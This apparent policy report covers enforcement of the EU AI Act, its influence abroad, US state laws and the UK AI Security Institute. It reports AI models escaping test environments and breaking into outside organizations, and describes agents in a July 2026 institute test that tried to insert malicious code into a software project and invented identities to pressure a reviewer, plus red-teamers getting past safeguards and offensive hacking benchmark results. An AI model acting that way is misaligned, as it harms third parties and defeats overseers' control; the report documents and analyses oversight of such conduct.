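The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request, evaluation or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid a fine by answering slowly. But the threat of a fine in 2030 may not much influence a company deciding whether to release a model next week.

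The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for enforcement of the AI Act. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules on models would come no earlier than the second half of 2027.

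### The AI Office's staff

In mid-2026 the AI Office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the evaluation unit at the end of July.

The safety unit had only forty people for this job, little more than one for each of the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's first requests. Some of those requests were about copyright, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortage, but evaluating even one frontier model would take several specialists away from reading the replies. Outside experts could help, though Christoph thought there were even fewer of them than AI Office staff. He also expected the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, to give the office new work supervising AI products whose makers also built the underlying model.

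Christoph reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit. Frontier models change greatly within a year, so a target four years away is not very ambitious.

### The summer incidents and the first requests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On July 31, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

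The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until August. He thought the requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

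Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that week but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission discussed the requests at its press briefing on September 1, the date that Mills gives for the letters. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency, which went mainly to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training data.

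The Commission took a harder tone on September 11, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A week later, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test. Three leading American developers had now lost control of a model in a test, so the problem clearly went beyond carelessness at one company.

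On October 9, Virkkunen opened the Scientific Panel's special meeting on loss of control and told members that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered three topics, beginning with security. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that she added that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

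By then the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Swiss news site Inside IT reported on October 12 (*EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk notes in his newsletter that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

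### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The second round of questions could lead to a dispute over the scope of the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts that the Act covers models that escape during tests.

The doubts start with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The definition, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the copy of the Act in the legal archive ETO AGORA.

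On the narrow reading, a developer testing an unreleased model has no duties under the Act for that model. The developer does not have to assess the model's risks or protect the model from theft until it prepares to sell it. Lawyers who read the exemption this way told reporters that it puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Such an exemption is sensible because researchers often have to build a risky model to learn how it behaves, and a law that treated every experiment as a product could drive this work out of Europe.

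The wider reading is that a developer has to manage risks while it builds and tests a model that it means to sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support. The duty to notify the Commission of a model usually arises before training starts, so the legislators evidently thought that the Commission's interest began before release. Article 2 also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the research exemption. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers is operating in the real world, although a developer could reply that the exclusion was written for planned trials and not for accidents.

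Much depends on whether and when the developer released the model. If it was already on sale in the EU, the words "before they are placed on the market" no longer apply, even if the developer was running a private test. If the developer released it later, the Commission could ask whether its pre-release assessment took account of the escape. If the developer never releases it, the narrow reading fits the text better, because the Act regulates general-purpose models mainly when companies put them on the market.

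A developer might also use an unreleased model for everyday work, such as writing the company's own software. The exemption covers research, development and prototyping, and ordinary office work is hard to describe as any of these. But the developer could argue that the duties never began because it hasn't placed the model on the market, or that all of an AI company's software work is development in some sense. A model that designs its own successor would be an especially difficult case, since it would be doing research and would also be among the most dangerous models to lose control of.

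The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and those models must meet Article 55. If the staff who ran a test use the same methods to assess the models on sale, an escape during that test is evidence that the methods are poor. The Commission could then ask about the test to judge the products, and Article 91 allows it to request any information necessary for this. Its questions about what the companies changed after the incidents would fit this approach.

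A fine for the escape itself would be harder to defend in court. The Commission's strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, would achieve nothing if the model was never on the market. Banning the model's sale in Europe would not allow the Commission to order the developer to delete it or stop training it.

### Whether the companies had to report the incidents

A developer's duty to report an incident is separate from its duty to prevent one, so whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report does not depend on how well it assessed the risks.

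Both companies signed the code of practice, so its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach could apply. Breaking into another organization's systems looks serious enough. However, if the narrow reading is right and the Act did not cover the model, neither did the reporting duty.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This slightly weakens the narrow reading in practice, because one of the two companies at the center of the dispute used the Act's own channel. It does not settle the legal question, because a company may report an incident as a precaution, and reporting is a small burden compared with a fine for staying silent.

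If developers did not have to report escapes during testing, the AI Office would depend on their goodwill, the press or the victims to learn about them, and victims may not know that an AI model attacked them. Mätzler mentions that the office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, which might help. However, EU whistleblowing law probably does not protect an employee who uses it in San Francisco.

### The cases in December 2026

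On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc notes that neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

Both American developers had therefore answered a European regulator, which is modest evidence that the EU has some reach over them. They had good reason to answer, because they risked fines of up to 3% of their turnover. But answering questions is the least demanding thing the Commission can ask of a company, and outsiders don't know how complete the answers were.

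The Future Society, Pour Demain and the safety group CeSIA wrote to EU leaders asking for the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report, for example about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations. The AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, so it could probably make these checks for only a few models at a time.

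The Commission has moved quickly by the standards of EU law. It sent requests three weeks after gaining its powers and could open proceedings within five months. Virkkunen expects more incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and the next may occur before the Commission decides how to respond to the first. If the Commission opens proceedings over the escapes, it will have to commit to an interpretation of the research exemption, which the companies can challenge before the Court of Justice.

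## Whether European rules change what companies do elsewhere

The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot tell OpenAI how to treat a customer in Ohio. EU rules might still affect that customer if OpenAI finds it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The argument that allies can replace US federal action depends on this effect.

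### Two forms of the effect

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, distinguishes two forms of EU influence abroad. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules in places where no law requires it. In the de jure form, other governments write rules influenced by the EU's. These governments may expect EU rules to be well made, or the EU may promote its rules in international bodies or through trade terms. Companies that already follow the rules may also lobby for the same rules to bind their local rivals.

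When OpenAI tests a model because the AI Act requires it, OpenAI is complying with EU law in order to sell in Europe. The Brussels effect is the further result that Americans get the tested model too. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the term loosely, and he treats the direct application of EU law abroad as a separate matter.

The GDPR is the usual example of a European rule changing what companies do outside Europe, but even in this case the effect was partial. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

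### Bradford's conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung, building on Bradford's work, list five conditions that make a de facto Brussels effect more likely. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

European rules change what companies do elsewhere only if the EU market is large and the companies sell both there and elsewhere. Both conditions hold for the American developers. It also helps that there are few of them, because if they all adopt a rule worldwide, none falls behind the others.

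EU rules can change what companies do elsewhere only if they are stricter in some respect than the rules there. They are stricter than US federal law, but California has narrowed the gap and in one respect requires more than the EU. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

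The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish companies that break them. This condition is the most doubtful, because the AI Office has a small staff and there have been no fines so far. A company that expects no penalty may ignore a rule even in Europe, in which case it has no European practice to extend to other countries.

Demand must also be fairly inelastic, meaning that customers do not leave when a rule makes a product more expensive or worse. Europeans could switch to a model with downloadable weights from a developer that ignores the code. Americans have more choice, since a rival can offer them a product without the European restrictions. They would notice a chatbot that refused harmless questions, unlike a risk assessment, which they would hardly notice.

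The last condition is that making separate products for Europe and elsewhere is expensive. Suppose testing a model costs $20 million. A company that has paid this can give Americans the tested model at no extra cost, while training another model for them might cost hundreds of millions. But if the EU requires a filter that would cost the company $100 million a year in lost American sales, the company will turn it off outside Europe if doing so costs only $1 million.

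### Duties per model and duties per market

Risk assessment and security are the duties most likely to spread beyond Europe. A developer usually trains one model and serves it everywhere, so it assesses the model once. Stolen weights work in any country, so guarding only the copies in European data centers would be pointless. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expected duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread more easily than most.

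The safeguards that follow from an assessment are easier to limit to Europe than the assessment itself. A filter is software between the user and the model, so a company could apply it only to European traffic. The AI Office would probably object to that if the filter was meant to prevent biological weapons, since a weapon made in America could still harm Europeans. A safeguard against manipulating European voters would be easier to confine to Europe.

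Companies can easily use different labels and notices in different countries. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act's transparency duties to have only a weak effect abroad, unless customers came to see labels as a sign of quality. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terminology, but that only Mistral, a European company, explicitly referred to the AI Act. Companies would not normally describe safety testing in a privacy policy, however, so the finding is mainly about disclosure.

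Companies can also withhold a single feature from the EU. Apple did this in June 2026 with its new Siri AI because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. According to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Apple had offered either to let rival assistants use the same features through an intermediary or to launch first and add the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission rejected both plans. The dispute changed what Apple offered in the EU but not in the US.

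### Models held back from Europe

Companies have also withheld whole models from Europe, or released them there later than elsewhere. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its chatbots had reached the EU 18 months after the United States. OpenAI released its video model Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Europe in late February 2025, according to Euronews (2025). Consumer and privacy groups replied that developers should make products that respect their customers' safety and privacy.

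The AI Act was probably not the main reason companies delayed or withheld AI releases in Europe, although TechRepublic's headline suggested it was. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of the 68 cases in the two markets, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

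The UK gives a rough idea of what would have happened without EU regulators. Its data protection law is much the same, yet the UK had fewer delays. GovAI suggests that EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. Few of the delays mattered much for access to the best models. The worst in the EU was a 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, and European software developers could use the model through the API from the start.

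GovAI found that no public model was delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. It thought US national security concerns might by then be a greater barrier to European access. But its data end before the AI Act's duties for models became enforceable, so the threat to leave Europe over those duties is still untested.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly, so a developer that skipped a European launch could still have to answer questions from the AI Office.

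### The forecasts of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They were most confident about certain "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. The Commission's draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add some. They thought such rules would probably spread for some models, particularly if companies had to change something as basic as training to comply. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

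The skeptics have so far been closer to right about whether other governments would copy EU rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought EU rules much less likely to influence US federal law, and Congress has not passed anything similar. They had considered some influence on American states plausible, especially on California.

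The evidence on companies is broader but weaker. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), the Thomson Reuters Foundation analyzed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based." The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 2,973 companies were based in the EU. If a fifth were, EU companies would have been about four and a half times as likely as the others to cite the Act. Many of the non-EU companies that cited it presumably sell in Europe, and those may only be describing a legal duty.

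### Safety frameworks before and after the code

The code's safety chapter applies to far fewer companies, and most of them already had a safety framework. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, almost two years before the final code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published two days after the code, predicted that the code would probably make companies' practices safer. Testing that prediction requires looking for changes to policies that already existed.

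The code came out on July 10, 2025. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the code's clauses with the frameworks then in use.

| Company | Framework in use in November 2025 | Signed the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic | May 14, 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | July 14, 2025 | No |
| xAI | August 20, 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | September 22, 2025 | Yes |

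The dates do not consistently link signing the code to changes in company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed but still had public frameworks that predated the final text, while Meta had refused to sign but had a new version four days after the code came out. Google and xAI may have been responding to the code, or may have updated their frameworks anyway as their models improved. Signatories may also have made changes that are not public, because they give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one they publish.

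None of this measures compliance. Stelling and colleagues compared company practices with the code's third draft but explicitly declined to judge whether anyone was complying with the law. To judge compliance, a researcher would need the unredacted reports and a way to check them against what the company's staff had done.

The code has at least become a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on California's law and existing company policies. A new developer that started from this draft would adopt much of the European approach, even if most of its customers were American.

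### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI is the clearest case because its *Frontier Governance Framework* names the laws it is meant to satisfy. The document came out on May 28, 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. It serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework, the April 2025 policy in the table, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

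OpenAI first tests a model to estimate which of three tiers of danger it has reached. In hacking, for example, a tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as if it has. It then adds safeguards, and does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

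OpenAI describes one such process for each covered model, with no separate one for Europe. Americans therefore benefit from whatever the EU added to it, but much of it has other origins:

| Part of the framework | Reason other than the EU | Likely without the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hacking and biological weapons | OpenAI's earlier policy and California's law | Yes |
| Publication of a framework | California's law | Yes |
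| Tiers for loss of control | California's law | Probably |
| Recording when the reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold | None obvious | Perhaps not |
| Harmful manipulation as a risk category | None obvious | Probably not |

The definition of loss of control uses California's list of crimes, covering conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The clause on recorded reasons, however, closely follows the code. OpenAI may have adopted only the wording, since it might already have been keeping such records.

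Manipulation is the best candidate for a Brussels effect. Kodama and Chen's comparison shows that it is on the code's list of compulsory risks but not on California's. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics had accused OpenAI of quietly dropping it from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since brought it back, probably because of the EU's rules.

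The manipulation section that returned to OpenAI's framework owes more to the EU than any other part, but it is also the least developed. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for this one, for which it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

### California and New York

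California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, resembles the code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader, according to IAPP's *CA’s SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

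California would probably have passed such a law without the EU. Its legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the code existed, but Newsom vetoed it. That bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 30% of the cost of the computing power for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 reflects the findings of a report that Newsom had called for, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes. At most, the code reassured legislators that companies could manage the duties in SB 53.

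OpenAI tried to use the code to limit its duties in California. On August 11, 2025, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that this would avoid duplication, and that federal and EU bodies could do testing that a state could not. Lehane cited the European rules as a reason not to apply a second set, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies bound by EU rules to lobby for similar rules elsewhere. The law Newsom signed seven weeks later applies to large frontier developers whether or not they have signed the code.

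New York's RAISE Act seems to follow California more than Europe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The act takes effect at the start of 2027 and keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In May 2026 an Illinois bill that would add third-party audits was awaiting the governor's signature, CIO Dive reported. The European code also requires outside evaluators, but so did California's vetoed bill, which called for annual audits.

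By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California for a tougher law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the hack of Hugging Face fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI had notified the EU of the same hack under the AI Act. A stronger California law could therefore bring American reporting duties closer to Europe's, but the immediate cause would be an accident in an American company's tests.

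## The UK AI Security Institute and testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has often had access to new American models before their release, whereas the EU's AI Office, under the code of practice, may receive only a report on the day of release. The institute cannot fine anyone, Britain has no law on frontier AI, and developers share their models voluntarily. A company can therefore end the institute's influence over a model by declining the test, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026.

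### How a test comes about

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, developers volunteered to let the institute examine models before release. Computer Weekly noted that a committee of MPs was worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not get some models in time. By July 8, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all providing their recent core models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

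How much the testers see depends on the company. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it did not offer to the public, and internal security information. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the researchers also worked with early safeguards and tried to get around them.

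Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and run separate tests with the safeguards on to see how well they work. The results can be very different. For example, a model might be able to hack into a bank's systems but refuse every request to do so.

The institute reports its findings to the company, which can fix the problems, and to the rest of the government. After testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, on advice to companies and regulators, a minister told the House of Lords (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The institute told him that developers were using AI to build their next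 models and that this seemed to be speeding up their work (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It added that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The institute publishes blog posts and papers, mostly about what models can do. It has good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but outsiders can't tell what else it leaves out.

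### Staff, status and the new name

The institute is a research organization inside a government department. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has drawn top specialists into government despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, several with British help, and Britain works with them through an international network.

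On September 7, 2026, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting they requested in July. The institute was dealing with a serious incident of its own for much of that time, which may partly explain the delay.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the name change from "safety" to "security" on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw a turn toward defense. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*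 cited a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* also described the change as significant, and contrasted it with the original promise to advance the world's knowledge of AI safety.

The institute kept most of its subjects after it was renamed, and the main addition was crime. In May 2024 it was testing models for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, the strength of their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously. In October 2025 a minister listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute still worked on loss of control, the danger Vance had passed over, and by February 2026 the government had committed to a fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

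Broader social concerns have become less prominent. The UK government's 2023 founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, also warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power and undermine trust in society. Neither concern is on Kyle's list or the October 2025 list. Both lists only give examples, so the omissions are weak evidence that the institute dropped any particular project.

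### Mythos Preview and Zero Energy

The institute's best-documented results are on hacking. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed the White House. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

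The second test was closer to a real attack. It used a simulated company network the institute had built, called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the test did not show how well it could attack those systems.

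Neither network had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

A month later, a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With only ten attempts, chance can change the score a lot. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would succeed three times or fewer about 27% of the time and six times or more about 26% of the time, so the better score on The Last Ones might not mean that the model had improved.

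The institute then built harder networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness its designers missed. On December 1 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

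| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
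| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The December result is much harder to attribute to luck. A model that succeeded three times out of four would have a 3% chance of solving the network twelve times in a row. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs were also cheap, with a median cost of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

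The conditions still favored the attacker. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But the error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed.

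According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the NCSC responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now. The institute also said that its result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability. This is useful work for an ally to do because it gave governments and customers more reason to believe the company's rating. But the institute published its findings about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so they reached the public too late to affect the launch.

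### The incident of July 2026

In July the institute caused a security incident while testing seven models. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

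Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). One exercise can't establish how often either model would behave like this elsewhere, particularly since faulty instructions led some agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. Agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too.

The testers had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so the models had not escaped. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters, which the institute can do as a "trusted testing partner." The institute had judged this setup acceptable for weaker models and was slow to reconsider. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of an alert on July 28, but the behavior had begun on July 25, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring for it.

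The institute has since restricted internet access in such tests and begun to introduce live monitoring. It also planned an outside review by METR. The institute's mistake resembled those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same summer, which makes it harder to argue that government testers are more careful than the companies they test, but the institute did publish a detailed account of its failings.

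### What companies did with the findings

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. There is less evidence of how the developers responded. The clearest documented effect is on Anthropic's safeguards. eWeek reports that findings from the government evaluations the company described in 2025 informed changes to them. No company is publicly known to have delayed or canceled a release because of the institute's findings.

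Anthropic did not hold back Fable 5, which it launched on June 9. That day, Xander Davies, the head of the institute's red team, wrote that he and a colleague had got past some of the model's safeguards within a few hours. After two more days of work, they had made "substantial progress" toward a method that would defeat the safeguards in general, according to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*. The institute had found a weakness before release but could only report it. The US government, acting on a report from Amazon, took the model offline everywhere three days after the launch.

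Anthropic may have had good reasons to go ahead. Testers with enough time can probably get past most safeguards to some extent, and a developer that waited for perfect safeguards might never release anything. A week later, a peer in the House of Lords asked the government to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and to give the institute power to delay a launch. The minister replied that the institute had tested the models and that the government had advised British companies, but did not commit to new powers.

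The American ban also interrupted work to fix the weaknesses. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that British testers could not help Anthropic with that work while they had no access to the model.

### The refusal of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the British institute for testing before release, although similar American organizations had access. Less than eight weeks earlier, Narayan had told Parliament about the access that Anthropic and the others were providing.

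The institute could still test such a model later, but it would miss the period when the developer can most easily change the safeguards. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the refusal "just the start of what is to come." According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious." He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

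One refusal does not yet establish a pattern, and OpenAI evidently kept cooperating that autumn, since the Zero Energy tests used versions of its models without cyber safeguards. The institute expects to test other developers' models on the same network, but the December results cover only OpenAI's.

### The promised law

Before the institute was renamed, the government told MPs that it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This second promise was modest, since the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers.

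In March 2025 a minister still described legislation as an ambition, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October, when a peer asked about binding powers for the institute, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. It repeated this position in January 2026, in the debate covered in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. Under this approach a medical regulator, for example, checks a diagnostic tool regardless of who built the underlying model. The approach works better for such a tool than for a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a power station, because no single regulator is responsible for the model itself.

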